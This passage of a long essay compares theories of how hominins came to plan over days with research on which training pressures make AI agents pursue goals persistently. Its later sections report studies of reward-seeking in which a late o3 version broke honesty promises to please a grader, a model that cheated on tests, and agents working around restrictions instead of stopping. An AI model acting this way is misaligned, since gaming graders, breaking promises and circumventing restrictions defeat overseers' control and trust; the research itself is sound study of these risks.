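González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the human brain in this model as a by-product, though its skills still bring in energy. The brain is not under direct selection because the model assumes that fertility depends directly only on follicles and that everyone has the same chance of survival. Being clever therefore doesn't help a female escape a leopard or survive a raid. The survival assumption is a serious limitation when comparing foraging with conflict, because staying alive may be one of the greatest benefits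 of planning for an attack.

### Why brain size is a poor measure of planning

Even a perfect explanation of brain size might not explain planning over days. A terabyte of skill counts the same in the model whether it helps someone crack a nut in a minute or prepare for a hunt next week. The model also leaves out winter and any delay between an action and its benefit, so a female who is good at finding today's food would do just as well in it as one who prepares for tomorrow.

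The fossils also show no obvious point at which brains became large enough for multi-day planning. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that hominin brains grew mainly within species rather than in jumps from one species to the next. Human brains have even shrunk somewhat during the past 10,000 years, according to studies that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite. In the same period, farmers began sowing crops that they would harvest months later.

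Comparisons between living species have a similar problem. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds are about as good as great apes at holding back a movement, despite having much smaller brains. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tried combinations of six commonly proposed factors and found that the choice of factors could change the conclusion about what drove primate brain evolution. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found evidence that both diet and social life affected brain size in primates. Even a reliable correlation between diet and brain size wouldn't show whether a difficult diet led to larger brains or larger brains made such a diet possible.

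### Self-control in 36 species

Testing behaviour directly avoids some of these problems. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) gave 567 mammals and birds from 36 species one or both of two tasks. In one, an animal found food in the same container three times, then watched someone move the food to another container. It passed if it didn't go back to the old one. In the other, an animal learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one without bumping into the front.

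Species with larger brains generally did better. Among primates, species that ate more kinds of food also did better, but those living in larger groups did not. Brain size and dietary variety together accounted for 80% of the differences in the combined score between primate species, and dietary variety had the larger independent effect.

This supports some connection between food and self-control, but not clearly the one the scattered-food explanation predicts. Primates that ate more fruit, travelled farther each day or had larger home ranges did no better. MacLean and colleagues suggest that flexible animals may be better at finding new foods when food is scarce. Alternatively, a broad diet may provide the energy for a large brain that evolved for other reasons. The pattern may not hold within a species, since *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes pheasants that did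 poorly on similar tasks but ate a wider variety of food.

A more basic objection is that the tasks don't test self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, reserves the term for choosing a better reward that takes longer or requires more effort. An animal facing the cylinder has no second reward to choose, so it only has to stop itself from reaching straight ahead. In Beran's view, the experiments are evidence of how certain kinds of inhibition evolved.

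Beran prefers a 2014 study in which Jeffrey Stevens compared how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward. Waiting times rose with a combined measure of body size, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range, but not with group size. Waiting is closer to goal persistence, but even chimpanzees, which waited the longest, lasted only about two minutes. The bonobo Kuno kept a tool for 14 hours, so a short wait in front of food doesn't show how long an animal can keep a goal in other circumstances.

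### Monkeys that wait for gum

Some of the best evidence that food can affect patience comes from two small South American monkeys. Common marmosets scratch tree bark and wait for gum to flow, while cotton-top tamarins mostly catch insects, which may escape if the monkey hesitates. The two species are similar in brain size, group size and how they raise their young.

In *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys*, Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005) let marmosets and tamarins choose between two food pellets at once and six after a delay. If a monkey preferred the six, the researchers lengthened the delay by a second in the next session, and if it preferred the two, they shortened it by a second. They continued until the monkey chose both options about equally often. On average, the marmosets accepted a delay of 14.4 seconds and the tamarins 7.9, and the least patient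 marmoset waited longer than the most patient tamarin.

The marmosets waited longer than they should have if they wanted to eat as fast as possible. They took about 8.4 seconds to get and eat two pellets, so at that rate six were worth up to 25 seconds of waiting and eating. Eating six took 18.5 seconds, which left less than 7 for the delay. The marmosets waited about twice that long, while the tamarins waited roughly as long as the researchers expected.

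However, this comparison involves only five marmosets and six tamarins, and the two species could differ in something nobody measured; marmosets might value a large meal more, for example. Stevens, Rosati and colleagues (2005), in *Will Travel for Food*, also tested the same two species with distance in place of delay, and found that tamarins would go farther than marmosets for the larger reward. Evolution may therefore have made marmosets patient in a way that suits feeding on gum, without making them better at pursuing goals in general.

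Other species fit the gum explanation to varying degrees. Paglieri and Addessi (2011), in *Why Capuchins Monkeys (Cebus apella) Have the Patience of a Saint?*, report that capuchins waited longer than marmosets and tamarins, and about as long as chimpanzees. They suggest that capuchins are this patient because they use tools to get food, which would support the extractive foraging explanation. However, *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* found that African greys, which eat many foods, outperformed macaws with more specialised diets, and concluded that diet couldn't fully explain the differences.

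De Petrillo, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, tested food against social life more directly. They compared fruit-eating ruffed lemurs with leaf-eating sifakas, which live in groups of similar size. They also compared ring-tailed lemurs, which live in large groups, with mongoose lemurs, which eat similar food but live in small families. Thirty-nine animals did six tasks, including waiting up to 30 seconds for a larger treat and trying to open a sealed box for up to three minutes. The researchers published their predictions and methods of analysis in advance. They concluded that the lemurs' ecology predicted the differences in performance better than their social lives did. This is stronger evidence than another correlation with brain size, but it comes from only four types of lemur and tasks that last minutes.

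This evidence is not enough to dismiss social life as a cause, because group size is a crude measure of it. A monkey may live among 50 others and never have to coordinate with any of them. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging* compared primates and found that those travelling farther each day had larger frontal areas. Population density, used as a measure of social challenges, mattered about as much as travel for the area at the very front of the brain. But it had no significant effect on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which was particularly active in volunteers making Acheulean tools.

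None of these comparisons can test Tomasello's explanation properly, because he argues that hominins began to cooperate in a way that other primates don't. The conflict explanation has a similar problem if it depends on raids that last overnight.

### Simulated prey in patchy terrain

Predation may also have favoured planning, particularly on savannas. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. In one version, the animal relied on habit, choosing a route that had worked before and following it to the end wherever the predator went. In the other, it planned by imagining up to 5,000 possible situations before each move and choosing the move that looked best.

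In open terrain, both versions survived about equally often, because the best routes usually ran along the edges. Dense clutter also left few good options. Planning helped most between these extremes, where patches of cover alternated with open ground and the animal could hide, double back or lure the predator the wrong way. This advantage disappeared if the animal couldn't see far. Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps between obstacles with those in natural habitats and found that the Okavango Delta in Botswana resembled the terrain that favoured planning. Some researchers think the delta's mixture of grass, trees and water is similar to places where early hominins lived.

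The simulation shows that landscape can affect how useful planning is, but it makes habit look worse than it probably was. A real animal that relied on habit would at least react when it saw a lion. An animal that always tried to keep the nearest bush between itself and the predator would be a fairer comparison. The simulated planner also has advantages that no antelope has, including a complete map and an accurate idea of how the predator behaves.

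The planner can examine only about six moves ahead, while the shortest route to safety takes at least fourteen, so it reaches its goal through a series of shorter decisions. As far as anyone knows, zebras and lions don't plan over several days, though they have long lived on savannas. Mugan and MacIver suggest that brain circuits first evolved for planning routes and were later used for other tasks, such as toolmaking. If so, patchy terrain could have given hominins a useful starting point, but something else would have to explain why they began to plan beyond the current day.

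### How the pressures could reinforce one another

The proposed causes may have worked together. Suppose a group learns to dry meat. Those who prepare enough before winter are more likely to survive it, so planning for seasonal shortages becomes an advantage. Large animals become more useful because less of their meat spoils, but hunting and butchering them takes reliable partners. The dried meat is also worth stealing, so the group has to watch its neighbours and perhaps arrange in advance who will guard the store.

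Learning could then speed up the process. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how brain size, group size and length of childhood might evolve together. Larger brains can hold more knowledge, larger groups have more knowledge to pass on, and longer childhoods give more time to learn it, so an increase in one can favour increases in the others. Knowing how to make a snare or dry meat would also make planning useful sooner, since a child who has learned the method doesn't need to discover by trial and error that the work will provide food later.

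The pressures can also weaken each other. If one person in a hunting party always remembers to bring cord and arrange the drying, the others can manage without planning much. Cooperation makes brains smaller in González-Forero and Gardner's model for the same reason. Cooperation would be more likely to favour planning in everyone if partners shared the food according to how reliable each had been, or stopped hunting with people who let them down.

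The causes need not have begun at the same time, either. Raids for stored food can't start until someone has stored some. But long before then, scattered food could have spread groups so far apart that reaching an enemy camp took a night. In both cases foraging would have come first, and conflict would then have made planning more valuable.

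## Which training pressures produce persistent goal pursuit in AI systems

Researchers who train AI systems can choose the training pressures, repeat the training under other conditions and examine the resulting system's internals. Nobody can rerun human evolution with milder winters or less hostile neighbours to see whether hominins would still have learned to plan. The AI experiments can show whether a proposed pressure can produce planning at all, though they can't show what happened to hominins.

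Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*. A program, called the agent, acts and receives a numerical score, the reward. An algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that led to high rewards becomes more likely. Nobody has to show the agent how to succeed. One complete attempt, such as a game or a coding task, is an *episode*. Game-playing agents usually start from random behaviour, while chatbots and coding agents start as *language models*, networks that have learned to predict huge amounts of human writing.

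### How much is a later reward worth?

Designers often make later rewards count for less, which is called *discounting*. The algorithm multiplies a reward T steps away by γ^T, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how much of its weight a reward keeps.

| γ | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
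| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can have one point now or three points later. Waiting is worthwhile for up to 109 steps, because three points delayed that long are still worth slightly more than one point now. If the wait is longer, the agent does better by taking the single point.

Discounting applies per step, however, and the length of a step varies between agents. If an agent acts once a second, an eight-hour night lasts 28,800 steps, and γ would have to be about 0.99998 for a reward in the morning to keep half its weight. If it makes one decision an hour, the same night lasts eight steps and reduces the reward's weight by only 8% at γ = 0.99. We therefore can't tell from the discount factor alone whether an agent has any reason to prepare for the next day.

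Training for language models often works differently. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies a method in which the model writes several complete answers to the same prompt and each answer gets one reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. A long answer's reward is usually not reduced for coming late, but nothing that happens after the episode ends affects it. Such training can favour long sequences of work within an episode without rewarding effects on the next one.

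Delayed reward also makes learning harder. If an agent succeeds after 1,000 steps, it can't tell from the reward alone which steps helped. An agent that never reaches the reward learns nothing from it, however high γ is.

### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for planning inside a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make a level impossible to finish. The player has to choose early moves to suit later ones, much as the maker of a cleaver had to prepare the core before striking the flake. Nobody had programmed the network to search through possible moves.

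The researchers trained *probes*, simple programs for reading information from a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. These predictions were often correct even before the agent had moved. The predicted routes also improved when the network had extra time to compute before its first move.

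A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity to represent a different route, which the agent usually took. This is much better evidence of a plan than puzzle-solving alone, which could also come from a large collection of habits. Archaeologists have no comparable evidence for ancient toolmakers.

The experiment shows that delayed reward can produce planning when early mistakes are hard to undo. Training on many different levels probably helped too, because a memorised route through one level would rarely solve another. Mugan and MacIver gave their simulated prey the ability to plan and measured when it was useful, whereas the Sokoban network learned to plan through training. But the network was designed to repeat computations between moves, which may have made planning easier to learn, and a network with a different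 design might have found another solution.

Sokoban tests how many steps ahead an agent can plan much better than it tests whether the agent persists in a goal. The whole board is always visible, including the squares where the boxes belong, and an episode ends after little more than a hundred moves. The agent never has to remember its goal through a distraction or leave the puzzle and come back.

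In foraging tasks, the food an agent seeks may be out of sight. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in varied computer-generated arenas, where they had to explore and remember where food was. The agents developed orderly ways of searching, a memory for food patches that combined several kinds of information, and implicit planning of future movements, all without a built-in planning system. This supports the idea that scattered food can favour memory and planning. However, the behaviour resembled that of foraging insects and rodents, so it doesn't explain why hominins came to plan further ahead than other animals that look for scattered food.

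### Hide-and-seek as an arms race

In the best-known experiment on competition, from 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned points when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned points otherwise. For the first 96 of an episode's 240 steps, the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned points.

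Over hundreds of millions of games, each side kept finding answers to the other:

1. The hiders used boxes to close off a shelter.
2. The seekers used ramps to climb over its walls.
3. The hiders took the ramps away or locked them in place before the seekers could move.
4. The seekers climbed onto a box and moved across the arena on top of it.
5. The hiders locked the boxes too.

The agents were not rewarded for building or for moving ramps. A hider gets no points when it locks a ramp, only later, when the seekers can't use it. If the discount factor γ were 0.99, a point 96 steps away would keep 38% of its value, enough to make preparation worthwhile.

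The arms race between hiders and seekers resembles the conflict hypothesis, in which attackers and defenders make planning more valuable for each other. But the agents may have learned habits rather than plans. A hider that has lost thousands of games to seekers using ramps could learn to lock the ramps at the start of every game without representing a seeker using them. Baker and colleagues mainly studied the agents' behavior, so their experiment is weaker evidence of internal plans than the work on Sokoban.

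Competing at hide-and-seek produced elaborate behaviour in that game, but it helped the agents only modestly on five new tasks that tested whether they had learned something more general. They did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of the tasks, which involved locking boxes, returning to a starting point or moving boxes to marked places. They did not do better overall at remembering how many objects had gone in each direction or at building a shelter around a given object.

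The usefulness of preparation depends on the environment as well as the opponent. Without movable boxes and ramps, the hiders would have had little to prepare. Opponents that keep adapting can make preparation more useful, but planning doesn't depend on competition, since Sokoban requires planning and has no opponent.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Persistence can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it for its own sake. Soubki and colleagues describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one round of training changes that answer's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals the covariance between the two:

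Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

Suppose a coding model keeps trying after an error in 20% of its attempts, and these attempts succeed more often than the rest. Training makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the other attempts become 0.875 times as likely on average. Persistence rises from 20% to 30%, and this increase of 0.1 is the covariance between persistence and the factor by which training multiplies each attempt's probability.

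This is a form of the *Price equation*, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait as it is passed on, which is zero here because a given answer has the same trait value whichever version of the model wrote it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts included a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. This makes sense for a model that is bad at arithmetic, because a suggestion right half the time is better than guessing among four options.

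Persistence could carry over to new situations in the same way. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most of the cases it had investigated, its agents had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage this, but the incidents alone don't show which training pressure was responsible.

### Does varied training favour a general strategy?

A trained habit, like an instinct for storing food, works only while conditions stay much the same. An agent that faces thousands of different tasks may therefore do better by working out what each one rewards.

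*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn reward without it. In the model, even if reasoning about reward is rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate by the end. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The model shows how variety could have this effect, but not how much variety a real system would need.

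Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI organisations, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The method predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

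The prediction is relevant to hominins because variety may also have favoured general planning over fixed routines. But the general strategy in these models is to attend to the score. Hominins had no grader whose preferences were useful to know across tasks, unless other people's approval played a similar role.

### Following the grader's wishes

During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. A model that does what it expects the grader to reward will usually behave the same way as one that does what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

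The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users or developers who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then followed the preference of the grader in its own documents, the researchers counted this as *reward-seeking*.

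Changing only the grader's preference would not have been enough to show whom a model was trying to please, because a model that reads that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please the users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which authority each model had learned to please.

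They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

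| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the later version's behaviour, because the two copies had the same training until they read the documents. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the early and late versions come from one run and the size of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests was also much more sensitive to the grader. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

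### A reward-seeker can be short-sighted

None of this shows that the models kept a goal for long. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, so it need not care about anything after the episode ends. An agent can also persist without seeking reward, for example by returning to an unfinished program after every interruption without knowing that anyone is grading it.

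Højmark and colleagues similarly note that a model can take actions that reliably earn reward without representing reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a pattern in a network that makes an agent more likely to pick up nearby rubbish. If picking up rubbish earns reward, training will strengthen the pattern, and the agent may look determined to clean the room even though it only responds to the nearest piece.

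A reward-seeking model would show persistence if it sought approval now to protect another aim for later. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, but their measurement doesn't distinguish it from seeking approval for its own sake. To test persistence, researchers would have to interrupt a task, remove the reminders of its goal, offer something easier that also earns reward, and see whether the agent returned to the original task. They would also need to run a version in which the original goal no longer mattered, since an agent that still returned might just be following a routine.

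### How long a task can AI agents complete?

The most widely used measure of AI performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers find out how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to a model's results. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

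*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave the first results, showing that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* described a much faster recent rise. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

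| Model | Time the tasks take a human expert | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

The longer estimates are less precise because the older task set had few tasks that took people that long. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Increasing the time by the same multiple can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

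A time horizon of a week refers to tasks that take people a week, not to how long the agent works. METR points out that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were five times as fast, it would finish 40 hours of human work in eight hours. It also wouldn't get hungry or tired, or have to sleep partway through.

The measure partly reflects dependent steps, because METR excludes tasks that people could easily divide into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task might be repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. Such work, like making an Acheulean cleaver, can involve many dependent steps without requiring anyone to keep a goal overnight.

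Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics, where a computer can check success automatically. It is harder to use where success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Delayed reward is a problem because training can involve millions of attempts, which is practical when a program's tests take a minute but not when each attempt is a research project.

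### Is training anything like evolution?

These experiments and the history of planning can inform each other only as far as training resembles evolution. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued that the two are alike in one worrying respect. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people now use contraception and pursue many aims that don't increase their number of children. Training might similarly produce capable AI systems with aims their developers didn't intend.

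In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. Natural selection changes genes, which influence how a brain develops, what it finds rewarding and how it learns. The person then learns from a lifetime of experience, and almost none of that knowledge enters the genes. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the connections that hold an AI system's knowledge and produce its behaviour.

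He also objects to treating modern people as ancient people who behave unexpectedly in a new environment. Someone who likes ice cream learned to like it by eating it. A modern person and an early hominin are like two AI systems with different training data, rather than one system before and after release. Developers can choose the data and correct bad behaviour while a model is learning, whereas natural selection could only act on the genes of people who had already lived.

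Pope similarly argues that human abilities grew suddenly because people began to pass on knowledge through culture. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Culture let knowledge accumulate far faster than genes could change. AI training already keeps what a system learns from one update to the next, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump from ending that loss of knowledge.

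The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI systems could create fast feedback loops of their own. Pope had accepted that AI might speed up AI research or look for new training data by itself, and Mowshowitz thinks these possibilities are important enough to justify continued concern. The researcher Steven Byrnes also prefers comparisons with learning within a lifetime, but he doesn't find them entirely reassuring. People keep learning without a supervisor, and their aims can change as they learn. A future AI system that kept learning in this way could develop aims untested in its original training.

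These replies are convincing reasons for caution, but they don't restore a close analogy with natural selection, and neither does the Price equation. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it applies whenever the members of a population become more or less common, whatever the cause. It can show how a trait spreads because it is associated with success, even if it doesn't contribute to that success, but it doesn't show which traits will be associated with success on a savanna or in a coding test.

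Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolutionary processes can plausibly also operate within a living brain. If so, evolution and learning are less sharply separated than Pope suggests. However, variation and selection inside one brain would still differ from selection among people over thousands of generations.

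### What survives the comparison

Language models and hominins also had different starting points, which matters at least as much as the difference in speed. Human writing is full of people who save for a house, prepare for a siege or spend years looking for someone. A language model can learn these patterns before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may only have to make them more common. Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a simple simulation that training can't amplify a trait if none of the available actions show it. Hominins had no such examples to imitate, and the first people to preserve meat or set a snare had to discover that the delay was worthwhile.

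The Sokoban and hide-and-seek agents are therefore better evidence about how planning could begin, since they learned long sequences of useful preparation without starting from human examples. We can infer that delayed reward is sometimes enough to produce planning, and that competition can encourage preparation but isn't always necessary. This weakens any claim that only conflict could have made hominins plan. It doesn't show that food mattered more than conflict, because the researchers chose the rules, the rewards and the designs of the networks.

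For language models, the safer inference is that training on long tasks will favour persistence if persistent attempts succeed more often. This follows from how the training works and needs no analogy with hominins. Whether the persistence lasts beyond the task depends on what else the training rewards. A model trained only on separate tasks may become very good at finishing each one without ever needing to retain a goal from an earlier session. Retaining goals becomes useful if the training also requires the model to resume unfinished work after a break.
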